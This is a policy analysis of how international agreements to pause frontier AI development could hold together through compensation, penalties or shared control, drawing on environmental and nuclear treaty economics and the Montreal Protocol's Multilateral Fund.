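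A treaty could also settle the terms before anyone has to stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and puts forward its own conditional treaty. AI development above a set amount of computing power would need rigorous oversight, including audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

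The review lists several incentives for joining besides the reduction in risk. Governments could pool money and talent in a joint research effort, and states behind the frontier could receive AI resources and technology. In one proposal it covers, states that met international standards would also restrict trade in AI products with states that did not. This restriction is closer to a penalty than to compensation, because it makes staying outside worse.

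Signing such a treaty early could reduce the compensation governments demand for their consent. A government that does not yet know whether it will be leading or trailing when the institutes order a pause has less reason to demand a lot than one whose training run is half finished. But it would reconsider on the day of the order, and whether it complied would depend on how well it could do by refusing at that point.

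Both proposals are designed mainly to bring in countries that are behind the leaders in AI. In "Chips for Peace", the United States would be a natural payer. Neither proposal would help much if the United States itself opposed a pause.

### Measuring the loss and paying for it

Compensation requires estimates of what each government gains or loses, and even climate modellers struggle to make them. Bréchet and colleagues say the relationship between rising temperatures and their effects is highly difficult to quantify. The harm that a pause in AI development would prevent is even harder to estimate, because that harm has never happened.

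Governments act on what they believe, however, so the arithmetic does not require the true figures. If A thinks a pause is worth 40 to it, A will be willing to pay accordingly, even if that figure is wrong. But the deal can fail if beliefs change. If a reassuring safety test led A and B to halve all their figures, keeping C in would be worth 20 to them, barely above the 18 that C needs, and a slightly larger cut would end the deal.

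C's loss does not have to be known exactly either. Suppose A and B know only that it is between 10 and 30. With an outside option of 3, C needs between 13 and 33, so an offer of 33 will keep it in. A and B may overpay by up to 20, but supporters of compensation can reply that the group as a whole loses nothing, since C receives the excess. If the loss could be anywhere from 10 to 60, the maximum offer of 39 would be enough only if the loss were 36 or less, which has a probability of about 52% if every figure is equally likely. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has an easier task because it pays developing countries for the incremental cost (the extra cost a party bears because it complies) of replacing particular chemicals.

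These sums treat one unit paid by A or B as worth one unit to C. This is roughly true when the payment is for idle data centres. A government that objects for military reasons might value each unit of money at only half, in which case A and B would have to spend 36 to give it the equivalent of 18. They could still afford that, but if it valued each unit at a third, they would have to spend 54, which is more than they gain. Payments in kind can be worth more to C than they cost to provide. For example, computing time freed by the pause might cost A only 10 and be worth 18 to C.

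Compensation also depends on who gains when a member loses ground. If C falls behind A because of the pause, A's gain offsets C's loss in the group's total, and A could in principle return its gain, perhaps by sharing its next model. But if the whole project falls behind an outside rival, no member has gained anything it could use to compensate the others.

Even a member with much to gain from a pause may be unable to pay compensation. In the treaty models, a country can offer up to the value of what it gains from cooperation. The government of a mid-sized country that fears a catastrophe might value preventing it at more than its entire annual budget, so in the models it could compensate almost anyone. But preventing a catastrophe brings in no revenue, so the government would have to raise the money through taxes or loans.

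## The case that compensation rewards dissent

Supporters of compensation take each member's losses and alternatives as given, and look for payments that would keep everyone in the project. Critics object that governments will behave differently if they expect money, even before anyone works out the payments. A farmer who loses land to a reservoir deserves compensation, but if the city announces years ahead that it will pay for every barn in the valley, farmers may build more barns, and the last one to sell can demand a high price.

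### Waiting for a better offer

A government that expects to be paid for agreeing to a pause later has less reason to agree now. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, worked out when this effect is strong enough to leave the world with more pollution than if nobody had offered any money.

In Hoel and Schneider's model, *N* countries with the same economy and the same exposure to pollution decide, once and simultaneously, whether to sign a treaty. Signatories choose the emissions that are best for the group. A country that stays outside chooses the emissions that are best for itself, but its reputation or trade suffers, and suffers more as the number of signatories grows. Hoel and Schneider then let the signatories pay outsiders to cut emissions, just enough to leave each outsider no worse off than if it had refused.

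For any fixed group of signatories, paying outsiders to cut emissions lowers emissions and leaves nobody worse off. But fewer countries sign, because a signatory can avoid paying outsiders by becoming one. In a worked example, Hoel and Schneider find that payments weaken the incentive to sign in proportion to (*n* − 2)(*N* − *n*), where *n* is the number of signatories and *N* is the total number of countries. The effect disappears if everyone signs, because there is nobody left to pay. The emissions below are for a case in which the ideal cut would be 60%.

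| Countries | Signatories, no payments | Signatories, payments | Total emissions, no payments | Total emissions, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.08 | 6.16 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 | 13.94 | 17.69 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 | 82.23 | 97.62 |

If none of the 20 countries cooperated, emissions would be 19.4. The treaty with payments therefore cuts emissions by less than a third as much as the treaty without them.

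Payments do this damage only where there would otherwise be a lot of unpaid cooperation. In the example with ten identical countries, where staying outside carries no penalty, only three countries sign a treaty without payments, and all ten together avoid 16 units of pollution. If the signatories could pay outsiders to cut pollution, as in Hoel and Schneider's model, only two would sign, but the total would rise to 28. The argument against payment thus depends on governments that would have cooperated to protect their reputation. Hoel and Schneider assume that staying outside is equally embarrassing with or without payments, and they add that payments might make it more respectable, which would strengthen their result.

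One reply is to have firmly committed governments pay the compensation, an arrangement that Petrakis and Xepapadeas study in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that the success of such schemes follows almost trivially from the assumption that these governments are committed.

A better reply is that a joint project would be small. In Hoel and Schneider's example, groups of up to eight countries all sign with or without payments. With nine, the number of founders in Forethought's plan, one country drops out, but the emissions cuts that the others buy exactly make up for it. These thresholds come from illustrative numbers and should not be taken literally, but a small group does have few outsiders to support, and everyone notices who is missing. Expecting compensation would damage a small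 project among allies only if at least one member was willing to pause unpaid, expected its allies to pay if it hesitated, and did not mind being seen to hesitate. Close allies probably would mind, although a government can hesitate respectably by saying that it wants more evidence of danger.

### What only the objector knows

A government that has already decided to accept a pause may still overstate what the pause will cost it, a problem economists call adverse selection. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, analysed this problem with the ozone layer negotiations in mind. A "core" of concerned countries wants to pay another country for environmental protection but cannot see that country's costs. If the core offers what a high-cost country needs, a low-cost country can claim to have high costs too and keep the difference.

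The core can respond by offering several contracts and letting the country choose. The choice reveals the country's costs if a low-cost country earns at least as much from the contract meant for it as it would by pretending its costs are high. Keeping a low-cost country's earnings down has its own drawback, as an example with a pause shows.

Suppose the payers value each of the first six months of a member's pause at 4, and each of the next six at 2.5. The member loses either 1 or 2 a month, with equal probability, and only the member knows which. Even the later months are worth more to the payers than the member loses, so a full year is worth buying in both cases. If the payers offer 24 for the year, any member will accept, a low-cost member makes a profit of 12, and the payers come out 15 ahead. They can do better by offering a choice of 18 for a year or 12 for six months. A high-cost member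 takes the six months and breaks even. A low-cost member makes 6 either way, so a small extra sum will persuade it to take the year. The payers are now about 16.5 ahead on average. They give up six months of the high-cost member's pause that were worth more than they cost, because shortening that contract reduces what a low-cost member could gain by posing as a high-cost one, and so reduces what the payers must offer it for the full year.

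Halving the length of the pause may make it useless if the danger is still there in the seventh month. The payers could then save money only by offering less and risking a refusal. Suppose A and B know only that C needs something between 13 and 33 to stay, and that every figure is equally likely. If they offer 33, C is certain to stay, and they keep 7 of the 40 they gain from its staying. If they offer 26.5, C accepts about two times in three, and they keep 13.5 when it does. The lower offer is worth 9.1 to them on average, so they would do better to make it, even with a one-in-three risk of losing C. Overpaying may cost the group as a whole nothing, but the governments that pay will probably still see it as a loss.

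Imitation by other members makes the problem worse. B gains 20 from a full pause and should be helping to pay for it. If B persuades A that it is in the same position as C, A has to pay 18 to each of them. That takes 36 of the 40 A gains from the pause and leaves it with 4, while B ends up with 38. A might still agree if the alternative were no pause. A third claim of 18, from a new member, would raise the total to 54, more than the pause is worth to A, and end the deal.

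*How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (2012) describes the same temptation more generally. Deep cooperation requires compensating states whose bargaining position it weakens, and under uncertainty, states that are not vulnerable have an incentive to claim that they are. Compensation may also cause delay. In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, Harstad (2007) models two countries with private information and finds that side payments create conflict and therefore delay, so prohibiting them is sometimes more efficient. Delay would be especially harmful before a pause, because training would continue while the members argued.

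Kerr's main remedy is to sign early, before governments know their own costs. Each would pay a fee to join and later receive compensation according to the costs it reported. Governments that turned out to have low costs would make a profit and those with high costs a loss, but none would expect to lose when signing. The payers would also no longer gain by asking for less restraint. Kerr thought it politically difficult to ask poor countries for such a fee. Charging one should be easier in a joint project, whose members already pay in capital at the start.

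The payers can also limit what members can hide. The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, made reporting a condition of funding, though Kerr notes that even basic data on the regulated chemicals proved hard to get. If members' costs tend to rise and fall together, the payers can check one member's claim against another's.

Among allies with similar data centres, that comparison would expose most false claims about idle chips, so governments could gain from exaggerating only if compensation also covered losses that nobody can check, such as lost military position or delayed benefits. Even then, a government could not exaggerate freely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would probably regard the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. If so, a member that claimed not to be worried would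 have to explain why.

### The last government to agree

Even if A and B know exactly how much C needs, they may have to pay it much more. C will stay for 18, and A and B together gain 40 if it does. If A and B have already bound themselves to pause and C has yet to sign, C can ask for 39, nearly all of that gain. Agreeing would leave C with 24 after its own loss of 15, and A and B with 21 between them, only 1 more than they would get by pausing without C.

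A formal veto makes this worse. If the charter lets C block the pause for everyone, A and B get nothing without its signature, so they would be willing to pay almost 60. C would settle for 15, because refusing would leave it no pause to exploit. The bargaining range therefore grows from 22 to 45. Every member with a veto would also prefer to sign last. Kerr saw something like this in the ozone negotiations, where India and China bargained hard for good terms before agreeing to sign.

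Governments can strengthen their position further through their choice of negotiator. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) models a project that needs unanimous approval, with payments that leave every negotiator equally satisfied. A negotiator who cares less about the project then brings home more money, so each country has a reason to send a reluctant one. If every country does, the negotiators reject many projects that their countries would have liked. In the model, this divides the chance of approval by the number of members. If sincere negotiators would approve a pause nine times out of ten, reluctant ones would approve it three times out of ten in a group of three, and once in ten in a group of nine. This can happen without anyone lying, because the negotiators really are reluctant.

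Since a pause is temporary, the members would have to keep deciding whether to extend it. Suppose the figures for A, B and C each cover six months, and C must consent to each extension. Over two years, C could ask for 39 four times, or 156 in total, when 72 would have covered its needs. If C accepted 18 the first time, the other members would also learn that it was willing to settle for that amount. Kerr points out that governments that expect to negotiate again hide such information for this reason, so C might become a strategic holdout in the first round to be paid well in the fourth.

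But signing last does not guarantee C everything. If A and B refuse to pay 39, C loses 21 compared with getting its way, so they may doubt that it would walk out. Whoever can make the final offer has the advantage, and in Kerr's model the side that designs the contract takes the whole surplus. If A and B could offer C 18 and credibly refuse to negotiate further, C would accept. Even if C had a veto, the equal division in Harstad's model would give each of the three members a gain of 15. C would then receive a payment of 30, which is twice what it needs and half of what it could have tried to get.

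Banning payments may not be better either, since C could then veto the pause. Harstad finds that allowing payments is still preferable when the members are few, their interests differ a lot and the project's value is fairly certain. A, B and C meet his condition unless a surprise could change the value of the pause by more than 30 for all three at once.

In a small project among allies, this mechanism would work only if the charter gave the dissenting member a veto, or if that member could continue frontier development alone, in which case the others would need its consent whatever the charter said. The member would also have to be able to press its demand without losing out elsewhere. Allies constantly negotiate about defence, trade and other matters, and one that extracts 39 this year may find the others less generous next year.

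### Programmes built to be bought out

The most serious objection is that payment encourages governments to start or enlarge AI programmes so that others will pay them to stop. Compensation can also lead to expansion when a government isn't trying to exploit it. Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build and would earn 14 in normal times, but only 4 if a pause restricts it to existing models. If a government thinks a pause is as likely as not, it expects to earn 9, which is less than the cost, so it does not build. If the other members promise to make up any earnings lost in a pause, it is sure of 14 and builds. If a pause then happens, the other members owe it 10 for lost earnings from a data centre it would not have built without their promise.

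The clearest evidence comes from payments for destroying industrial waste gases. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could earn saleable credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and by-product of the refrigerant HCFC-22. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less of the waste gas when they could not claim credits for it. EIA, an environmental campaign group, reported that many plants produced exactly the amounts eligible for credits, and that one stopped making the refrigerant when its eligibility ran out and resumed when it could earn credits again. Russian factories responded similarly to another UN crediting scheme. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* reports that one plant's generation rate for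 the gas SF6 rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%.

These factories earned thousands of credits for each tonne of waste gas they destroyed, Schneider told Scientific American in *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Frontier AI is far more expensive to produce than waste gas, so a government would hardly build a whole programme just to be compensated for stopping it. But it might well order more chips than it otherwise would, or start a training run early, to increase its compensation.

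Nuclear programmes are a closer match, because governments run them and rivals fear them. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) shows that even US allies have used them to bargain with the United States. In the 1960s Italy played up the prospect of going nuclear to get more military assistance, and Japan did the same to recover Okinawa. The Central Intelligence Agency predicted in 1975 that such cases were "likely to become more common". But Volpe says that countries rarely acquire the technology just to have something to trade, and that they usually want it for energy or defence and discover its diplomatic uses afterwards. He finds that their bargaining position is best when they first become able to produce the material for a bomb, because promises to stop become harder to believe as a programme advances. If the same is true of AI, a fairly modest programme might attract an offer.

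Bas and Coe argue that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, and that the late deals have to be more generous. A state that expects a late deal will therefore refuse an early one and keep building, and they find support for this pattern in the historical record. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, nevertheless recommends that the United States buy out its allies' sensitive nuclear technology, but only before they have built anything difficult to give up. He acknowledges a high risk of moral hazard, meaning that the offer encourages the behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

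Spaniel (2019) gives the best reply. In his model, a state does not build if doing so is very expensive or would provoke a credible threat of war. In the cases between, its rivals immediately offer concessions worth as much as the finished programme, and it accepts at once because building first would gain it nothing. This requires the payers to know what the programme would be worth and to start paying before there is anything to stop, which voters may find hard to accept.

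Compensation can also discourage a government from preparing for a pause. In Harstad's account of investment, a country that lowers its own costs before a negotiation ends up with a larger share of the work, so countries invest too little. A member of a joint project could reduce its losses from a pause by adapting its data centres to serve customers with existing models, but it could then claim less compensation. Agreeing on each member's obligations in advance would remove this problem, since a member that cut its costs would keep the savings.

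This could happen among allies only if members kept substantial national programmes alongside the joint one and compensation rose with the size of those programmes. If the project owns nearly all the chips, a member has little of its own to enlarge. A government outside the project has more room to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states' incentives when entering an agreement may be sensitive to the capability gap between the leader and the next closest state. An outsider that saw members being paid to pause could narrow that gap before asking to join.

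## The case for penalties or shared control instead of payment

A side payment gives a member a reason to stay in a pause. The other members could instead penalize leaving, so that nobody would profit from objecting. Several AI proposals take this approach. Other critics of payment think that neither money nor punishment will persuade a government that objects for military reasons, and that it will pause only if it gets a share of control over what happens next.

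### Shutting refusers out of AI trade

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organisation that would check whether countries regulate AI to an agreed standard and certify the ones that do. Certified countries would not sell AI chips or models to uncertified countries, or import AI products that those countries had helped to make. One reason for an international scheme is the risk of a regulatory "race to the bottom" (Harack, 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*). Aviation already works in a similar way. The United States can ban a country's airlines if the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

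In the weaker version of the plan, the organisation only asks governments to adopt the trade restrictions. In the stronger version, a country gets its certificate only if its own law already contains them. Normally each government wants offenders punished but would like another government to bear the cost. Under the stronger version, the restrictions apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. The drawback is that if one or two large markets left, others could follow.

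Some evidence supports tying a treaty to trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found better results from treaties that deal with trade or finance and provide for enforcement. But governments may include enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement explains less of their success. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. The certification plan does not call for a pause, but a joint project could make observing one a condition of the certificate.

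Forethought's plan also excludes countries that are not in good standing from all AI-related trade. Members decide by a two-thirds vote which countries are not in good standing.

The harshest proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Their treaty, led jointly by the United States and China, would stop the development of more capable general models, possibly for decades. Only members could own or run large clusters of AI chips. Non-members would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, then diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If credible evidence showed that a country was working towards superintelligence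 anyway, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its chip clusters.

All three proposals punish conduct, such as training a forbidden model. A member that votes against a pause but complies with it has committed no such violation, and penalising the vote itself would discourage governments from saying what they think.

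### When a withheld benefit is a penalty

A penalty takes away something a government would have had without the agreement, while a withheld benefit is something created by the agreement that governments miss out on if they refuse to take part. Forethought's plan contains both. Access to the project's models is a benefit the project can withhold, because the models would not exist without it. A ban on trade in AI products is a penalty, because countries already trade in them. The rule that only members may buy frontier chips is also a penalty, at least for the many governments that can buy them today. A government left out of the project's promise to respect sovereignty might well see its exclusion as a threat.

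A dissenting member will see no difference once it depends on the benefit. If its hospitals already run on the project's models, losing access does the same damage whatever the contract calls it. The arithmetic does not distinguish between them either. If *k* is the cost that the others impose on a member that leaves, the condition for staying becomes

*P* + *s* ≥ *O* − *k*.

In the earlier three-member example, C lost 15 in a full pause and would get 3 by leaving. A payment of 18 would keep C in the project, but so would a penalty of 18, or a payment of 10 combined with a penalty of 8.

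A and B have to make a payment every time C stays, but they lose from a penalty only if C leaves anyway. This makes penalties useful when A and B do not know how much C would need to stay. If the figure is between 13 and 33, a credible threat of a penalty of 33 will keep C in the pause, and A and B keep all of the 40 they gain from its staying. C also has no reason to exaggerate its losses, because nobody is offering to cover them.

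C, however, ends up 15 worse off than if nobody had paused. A government that foresees this may refuse to join the project, or join only if the charter rules out such penalties. Penalties can therefore discourage governments from joining, even though they avoid payment's problem of giving members a reason to hold out.

### Who would carry out the threat

Penalties also cost the countries that impose them. Suppose it would cost A and B 12 in lost trade to inflict 18 on C. If C leaves, they still get 20 from pausing without it, but only 8 if they impose the penalty. Unless the penalty would bring C back or deter another country, they would do better not to impose it, and C knows this. The stronger version of the certification plan addresses this problem because A would lose its own certificate, and with it its AI trade with B, if it didn't penalize C. But if neither A nor B penalizes C, no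 country is left to punish them.

Import bans may be easier to sustain than most sanctions because some domestic companies gain from them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, points out that AI companies outside an agreement could undercut companies inside it, which have to pay for compliance. Banning the outside companies' services would protect those inside, although chip makers would lose customers. The team also warns that every country outside the agreement needs costly monitoring, which may put off small countries with little intelligence capacity.

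A government that continues in secret is harder to punish than one that leaves openly. If C could continue in secret and inspectors would catch it only half the time, the threatened penalty would have to be 36 to deter it as much as a certain penalty of 18. Trade bans also do little against military AI, because an army does not need to export its models, and denying the army chips would hurt it more.

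But a chip embargo works slowly. A government that loses its supply can keep using its existing chips until they wear out or become obsolete, which takes years. A member with full data centres would hardly notice an embargo during a six-month pause. The threat is much more serious in a ten-year pause, or for a government that has yet to build its data centres.

Penalties are weakest against the governments whose consent matters most. Under Forethought's plan, enforcing the project's agreements requires two-thirds of the votes. The United States has at least 52%, so it could block any penalty against itself. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council decides whether a member has broken the rules and can call for sanctions. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so it could not find either country in violation without that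 country's agreement. Other members could still act on their own, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war worse than most of the losses the attack was meant to prevent.

Smaller members have some leverage over the United States. Forethought lists threats they could make to get it to join an international project, such as withholding the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, closing their markets to American AI, or forbidding their citizens to work on American projects. It suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because a country that keeps control of most decisions would give up little by joining. It would give up much more by accepting a pause, so the threats would have to be more credible.

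Even weak states sometimes endure penalties rather than comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

### Why money may not answer a security concern

When penalties fail against North Korea, it is partly because the government believes its weapons keep it safe. People who favour shared control expect penalties to fail for the same reason against a government that sees frontier AI as essential to its defence. Such a government worries about what a stronger state might do to it later, and money is useful only as long as it can keep and spend it. A rival that gained overwhelming power through AI could take back what it had paid or stop paying.

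*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources in a world with superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them, so both could gain by agreeing beforehand to share. But once one of them has won, it no longer has an incentive to share. A promise of future revenue is therefore least reliable if another member wins, which is the outcome the dissenting member fears. Control is more reliable if the member already holds it and the others cannot build the next model without its cooperation.

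The argument against cash is convincing, but it does not rule out other compensation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join an agreement as a choice between cooperating and racing. In a simplified version, an equal agreement is worth 1 to a state and losing the race is worth nothing. Suppose the leading state has an 80% chance of winning, values victory at 2 and thinks racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.96, which is less than the agreement, so the state joins. If it puts the risk at only 10%, racing is worth 1.44, and it refuses. The paper suggests that the trailing state could then offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth at least 0.44 to the leader. They could be votes or security guarantees,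 and money would fail only if no amount of it were worth that much to the leader's government.

### What a share of control would include

Votes would give a dissenting member influence over the terms of the pause, such as what counts as a more capable model and what evidence would justify starting again. Joint oversight would let it check for itself that the others had stopped. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each run their own verification, receive all the information that the treaty's technical body collects, and send inspectors who must approve any training run above 10²² operations. Other members may also use their own intelligence services to monitor compliance, but the treaty does not entitle them to all the technical body's information or a say over training runs. They can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the United States and China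 decide whether it happens.

The most valuable right might be a veto over restarting. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If China resumed development seven months before the United States did, that lead would be gone, even if both had observed the pause until then. If a member had a veto, nobody could lawfully restart without that member's consent. A trailing member could use the veto to insist on access to the next model, which would be a form of power-sharing.

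However, this veto would mainly appeal to a government that fears others will restart first. A government that objects to the pause because it wants the benefits of new models soon would not want the other members to have vetoes too, but the others would probably ask for them. If nine members each had a veto and each independently had a 90% chance of approving a restart, the chance that all nine would approve would be only about 39%.

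### How the dissenter could use its share to end the pause

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members disagree. If the pause continues until everyone agrees to end it, a veto can only prolong it, but if the pause expires unless members renew it, a veto over renewal lets a single dissenting member end it. Giving opponents extra votes can also end the pause. Suppose nine members have one vote each, renewal needs two-thirds, and six members support the pause, which is just enough. If the three opponents each received a second vote in exchange for their consent, the six supporters would hold only half of the votes, and the pause would end at its first renewal.

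Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this danger. Their treaty has no expiry date, and its limits on training stay in force unless both the United States and China agree to relax them. The technical body can order a pause in an approved training run that shows worrying behaviour, but either government can veto that order. Emergency changes to the limits also lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Either government could therefore block the kind of sudden pause a joint project might need.

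Under joint oversight, inspectors and engineers learn how others build their models, and a member could use this knowledge to restart alone. Votes and knowledge would also be hard to take back, whereas the project can stop a payment made in instalments.

Shared control may also reward dissent. If a government can get a veto by claiming that a pause threatens its security, other governments have a reason to make the same claim. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and co-authors consider a similar rule for AI. Such a rule would give powerful states a reason to take part, but would also give others a reason to catch up. A project could reduce the problem by giving every founder the same rights before anyone objects. It could also write down the conditions for a restart in advance, which would leave less to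 bargain over. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states may have more confidence in conditions that have worked in earlier agreements.

### Payments that both views accept

Supporters of penalties still want to reward countries that join. The MIRI team would give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and would have wealthier members give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. Scher and colleagues also consider payments within countries. Governments could buy chips from owners who hand them over for monitoring, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to approved sites. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work as an example of incentives complementing penalties. Such payments compensate people and companies for complying, whether or not their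 government objects to a pause.

Forethought's plan likewise combines the threat of exclusion with a share of the profits, and both would be needed if exclusion alone were too small a penalty.

Supporters of shared control could accept money for losses unrelated to security, such as idle data centres. They could also accept compensation that directly reduces the fear of falling behind. Forethought suggests that members promise the United States first access to advanced chips and refuse to supply countries that are not in good standing. If the United States opposed a pause because it feared an outside rival, this second promise could be worth more to it than cash, since it would slow the rival down during the pause.

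## Whether the Montreal Protocol's fund secured lasting cooperation

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has combined payment, trade penalties and shared control for more than 35 years. It is probably the best example for supporters of compensation, because its Multilateral Fund pays India and China, which at first refused to join.

### What India and China held out for

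The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It promised developing countries little beyond a grace period. During that period, they could use more of the chemicals before taking on any commitments (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*).

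India and China used very little CFC per person, but they had more than a third of the world's population and expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. If those refrigerators ran on CFCs, they could cancel out much of the reduction made by other countries. By staying outside the treaty, both countries could have cheap cooling with an old technology that they could make at home.

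Both governments argued that rich countries had done nearly all the damage, and that Western companies owned the patents on the substitutes. They asked for new money on top of existing aid, access to the technology, and a say in how the money was spent. India also wanted its obligations to depend on getting them. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change.

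The London meeting gave India and China most of what their governments wanted. It set up the fund with $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million to follow if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The extra money came to about four cents per person in the two countries. The meeting also extended the treaty to ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, so both countries joined a stricter agreement than the one they had refused.

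The parties compromised on India's demand for conditional obligations. The amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on money and technology. A developing country that has received too little of either can notify the other parties that it is unable to comply, and they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider its case. The United States secured a sentence stating that the fund was without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental issues.

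India and China faced real costs, but they also gained by holding out, as critics of compensation would expect. But the gain went to developing countries as a group. Mexico, which in 1988 became the first country to ratify the treaty, could claim money from the fund on the same terms as India and China. If only one small country had held out, it would probably have gained nothing.

### How the fund decides what to pay

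Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty. An Executive Committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries decides which costs qualify and approves each project, so a government cannot simply bill the fund.

When the parties themselves decide on the fund, they are supposed to seek consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the donor countries and a majority of the recipients. Donors therefore cannot cut payments alone, and recipients cannot vote themselves more money, although they outnumber the donors by about three to one. The parties have hardly tested such rules. In July 2026, a dispute over a committee seat nearly led to a vote, but the countries involved settled it in time. The Ozone Secretariat said a vote would have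 been the first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's 40-year history.

A project usually starts with a national plan, which the government draws up with the World Bank or a United Nations agency. The fund's staff check the costs before the committee sees the plan. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $900,000 on pumps, sensors and ventilation because the new gas for its insulating foam is flammable. It will also pay $200,000 more for chemicals at first and save $100,000 on electricity, so the incremental cost is $1 million. If investors from rich countries own 15% of the factory, the fund deducts their share and pays $850,000. It would not pay for a new production hall that the owner wanted anyway.

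The list of eligible costs includes the "enforced idleness" of factories, a cost that would also arise in any AI pause. The parties saw that paying for idle factories could encourage companies to build them to be paid for closing them, so the committee set cut-off dates. For CFCs and similar substances, it refused to pay for converting any capacity installed after July 1995.

The fund paid China $150 million to close its CFC factories and offered it up to $385 million to end most production of HCFCs, the less harmful gases that replaced CFCs. The fund pays this money in instalments after independent checks, and reduces the payments if a country exceeds its limits.

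These rules still left one incentive to expand. Developing countries' CFC limits were percentages of their average use in 1995–1997, so a government that let its industry grow until then got a higher limit. A pause would create the same incentive if compensation depended on how many chips a member was using on the day the pause began.

### What the treaty achieved

Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has 198 parties, including the European Union. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By 2022 donors had paid more than $4.5 billion into the fund, an average of roughly $150 million a year.

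The fund now also pays for reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which the parties added to the protocol in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. HFCs replaced the earlier gases and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each.

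Some of those targets were easy to meet. Of 84 approved plans, 69 set a 2029 limit above the country's average use in 2020–2022, according to an EIA briefing (2026). Five countries still exceeded their first limit. The two that exceeded it by the most, Cabo Verde and Mali, had no approved plan. This may mean that the money and advice helped countries that had one, or that governments too weak to write a plan are also too weak to control imports.

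The parties have rarely punished a member country. Sollberger and colleagues report that in November 2025 North Korea became the first member whose right to trade in HCFCs the parties suspended.

### Did the money do the work?

India and China joined soon after London, but other parts of the treaty also gave them reasons to do so.

The treaty's limits on trade with non-members also gave governments a reason to cooperate. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. Taiwan, which could not join because few governments recognise it as a state, complied to protect its exports and received no money from the fund. South Korea, another large exporter, joined in 1992. It counts as a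 developing country under the treaty but does not ask for money, and neither do Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. All of these economies could afford to comply without help, so their choices are weak evidence of what India would have done without the fund.

The grace period also helped, because it made joining almost free for ten years. Mexico, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria all ratified in 1988, before the fund existed and before the trade limits applied.

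Cheap substitutes kept costs low for everyone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and some factories that had cleaned electronics with CFCs found methods that needed no solvent. Refrigerators could keep food cold with a different gas. Without such substitutes, the fund would have had to compensate people for going without refrigerators, and $150 million a year would have covered little of that loss.

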